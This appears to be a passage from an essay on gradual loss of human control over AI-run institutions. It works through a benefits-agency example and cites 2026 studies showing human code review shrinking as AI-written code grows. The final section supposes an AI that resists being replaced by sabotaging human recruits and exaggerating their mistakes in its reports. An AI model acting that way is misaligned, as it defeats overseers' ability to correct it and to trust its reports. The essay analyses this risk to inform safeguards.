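One objection is that institutions continually face new situations, such as new laws, epidemics and new kinds of fraud, so AI systems that can't adapt would fail and people would take the work away from them.

Suppose a new law makes a tenth of the agency's familiar cases unfamiliar. Exceptions rise from 3,000 to 12,700 a month, but the caseworkers can still handle only 3,000, so the backlog grows by 9,700 a month. If the developer takes three months to retrain the AI on cases that staff have decided under the new law, 29,100 people will be waiting. This would be a scandal in many countries, but the AI would still be settling 87,300 other cases a month that nobody else could handle. The agency would sensibly hire temporary staff and get the AI retrained quickly, and would then depend on it as much as before.

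An AI system loses its authority after a failure only if somebody else can do the work. Shortly after automation, the former staff are still available, so it is reasonable to object that a failure would end the system's authority. Ten years later, when those staff are no longer available, the institution will probably respond to the same failure by repairing the system and leaving its authority in place.

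The AI also has to recognize an unfamiliar case to pass it on. If a new kind of household fits the old form, the AI may decide its case incorrectly without creating any backlog. These errors hurt people but rarely threaten the AI's position, because few people see them.

A much larger failure could end an institution's dependence on AI without giving control back to people. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes many automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Each failure disturbs other systems, and people can no longer run things without them. Weak novelty-handling helps cause this catastrophe, which would also count as loss of control under Chin and colleagues' broad definition.

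### Whether authority that people can revoke is really lost

The agency's director can still switch the AI off, and it will obey, so many people would say she has not lost control of it.

For a single agency this is mostly right. Two years of hiring is expensive, but it falls short of the extreme cost in Bengio and colleagues' definition. The agency doesn't have to match the AI's performance immediately. It could automatically renew all existing benefits for six months, accept some fraud and errors, and assign its staff to new applicants. It could also borrow trained people from elsewhere.

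These options are less useful if every agency, bank and insurer has made the same change. They would all have to recruit from the same small group of experienced people, and crude emergency rules in one institution would cause trouble in others that rely on its decisions. A government would still have the legal right to switch the systems off, but if it did so everywhere at once, it might be unable to pay pensions or supply hospitals. Christiano describes leaders who one day find that they have only nominal authority over their own institutions. Leaders could be in a milder version of this position long before any AI disobeys, if the systems would still stop when ordered but their institutions could not function without them.

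The objection does suggest a useful precaution, which is to keep it easy to withdraw the AI. Suppose the agency always gives a random tenth of its familiar cases to people. It would need 97 more caseworkers, or 127 in total. In an emergency, the staff could then triple to 381 and again to 1,143, so the agency could take everything back in one year instead of two. The agency could also continually compare these caseworkers' decisions with the AI's. But it would pay 97 salaries for work that the AI could do, and competing companies would find that expense harder to justify.

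### Slow adoption and the growth of oversight

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces methods such as LLMs, and innovation turns them into products such as AI code editors. Diffusion takes longest, because people and organizations have to change how they work. He also sees a large gap between models and useful products, so people may not delegate important work to a system just because it scores well on tests.

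In a 2025 example quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan noted that about a year after reasoning models came out, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7 percent of its paying users were using them on a given day. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, stresses that their view does not depend on any one model being disappointing. Impressive results such as GPT-6 Astra's therefore don't refute it.

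Narayanan and Kapoor also expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. If they are right, the agency would retrain many of its caseworkers as auditors instead of shrinking to 30 caseworkers, and those auditors would know the work well enough to take it back from the AI.

Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the gradual scenario than it seems, because the scenario doesn't require speed. If the agency starts with 1,000 caseworkers and a fifth of those remaining leave each year without being replaced, about 30 are left after 16 years. The agency doesn't have to dismiss anyone, so there may be no decision that would start a public debate. Slow adoption does give legislators and courts more time to notice what is happening, but this only helps if they use that time.

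The claim about supervision is more important. If human oversight grows as fast as the AI's work, people will probably keep the knowledge and staff they need to stop relying on it. There is now some evidence on this from software development, where AI has spread unusually quickly.

### What happened to human review of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, as measured by pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

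The company reached the goal after ten months. By then it was labeling about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none before the mandate. Total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
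| Share with a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these figures share a baseline, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 68/89), so human oversight grew with adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). Human reviews also became less detailed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

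AI caused only part of the increase in output. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5, and general trends at the company account for the rest of the increase. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

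Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in projects created since 2022. In older projects, output rose by only about 12 percent, which could be due to chance. This partly supports the objection that institutions won't hand over work that AI does badly. Older projects may contain many quirks that are new to a model, but they also use older technology, and He and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of age and technology.

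Quality did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed no larger a share of the changes than before, and the company accepted roughly the same share. These crude measures can miss defects that take a long time to cause trouble. Good quality alone is not reassuring about loss of control, because people delegate more to systems that work well.

The evidence from open-source projects is less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17 percent of pull requests contained traces of AI use. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a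 few very productive people may account for much of it.

Review was rarest for the contributors the study calls fleet operators. Their review rate was about 50 percent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and later fell below 30 percent. Their work therefore already got less review than other contributors' work, but the further drop is larger than chance would explain.

Developers also use AI to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 13 and 23 percent, depending on the type of use, let it generate review comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI because they had too many pull requests to read. If so, delegating the writing of code creates pressure to delegate the checking too, and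 each step looks reasonable to the people who take it.

This evidence concerns the early part of the mechanism. People delegated more and checked a smaller share of the results, but none of these studies tested whether an institution could take the work back. The company's developers had written code without AI two years earlier, so most of them could presumably do it again. Going back might halve the company's output, which would be painful but far from extremely costly in the sense that loss of control requires.

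A lower review rate is also ambiguous. Reviewing every trivial change wastes time, and automated reviewers may catch mistakes that tired people overlook. The review figures also don't record whether a developer read AI-written code carefully before submitting it. He and colleagues regard their company as close to a best case for AI adoption, with unlimited budgets for AI tools. Software is also unusual because tests give quick feedback and companies can usually undo a bad change. A welfare agency or an army might delegate more slowly and have more trouble noticing mistakes.

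To learn whether dependence on AI is becoming irreversible, researchers would have to observe an attempt to reverse it. An institution could switch off its AI for one week a year and record how much of the work its staff can still do. A fall from 60 percent to 20 percent over five years would be much stronger evidence of this than any review rate.

### If people tried to take the work back

Suppose the benefits agency's managers learn about the 970 wrong decisions a month and consider returning to human caseworkers. Hiring 970 more caseworkers at $60,000 a year each would cost $58.2 million a year. The AI makes 11,640 mistakes a year. Ignoring the AI's running costs, the change would pay for itself only if the average mistake did more than $5,000 of damage, even if the caseworkers made no mistakes. If they made half as many mistakes as the AI, the threshold would be $10,000.

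The AI does not have to do anything to benefit from this calculation. If the managers ask it how much replacing it would cost, an honest answer may be enough to persuade them to keep it.

Many people would also defend the arrangement. Applicants have become used to getting a decision within minutes, the finance ministry has spent the savings, and the company that supplies the AI wants to keep its contract. In one version of Critch's story, governments cannot shut down the production web without a civil war against its companies and the people who depend on them. In a milder conflict, lawyers would look for new arguments and lobbyists for new allies. They would be improvising for their own interests, but they would also protect the AI's position, whether or not the AI could have come up with the same tactics.

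Competition also makes it hard to take authority back from AI systems. Christiano expects that some states may try to slow down but will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Similarly, a company that took work back from AI would have higher costs than rivals that didn't.

This protection has gaps, however. Applicants want quick decisions and don't care which system makes them, so if a supplier's AI turns out to be dishonest, they will probably accept a competitor's. That switch would thwart a particular AI system with goals of its own, but it may change very little about the passive form of loss of control, because the work passes to another AI system rather than back to the caseworkers.

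People can also reduce their dependence gradually. A legislature could require agencies to give a tenth of cases to human caseworkers in the first year and a fifth in the second. As the staff grew, beneficiaries would have less to fear from a complete withdrawal of the AI system and would resist it less. An AI system that simply does its job would cooperate and help train the new caseworkers.

An AI system that wanted to keep its authority would have a harder task. It could begin with familiar methods, such as sending the recruits confusing cases or exaggerating their mistakes in reports. But auditors might compare its reports with the original files, judges might order the agency to hand over its records, and legislators might change the rules again. Such opponents can respond in ways it has never encountered, so it would have to improvise unless it already controlled enough weapons or infrastructure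 to seize power by force.

How much improvisation the AI needs therefore depends largely on when people act. The agency could most easily build a reserve of human caseworkers in the first years after automation, while its former staff are still available. But the AI would have made few visible mistakes by then, and the director would have trouble justifying several million dollars a year for people to do work the AI was already doing well.
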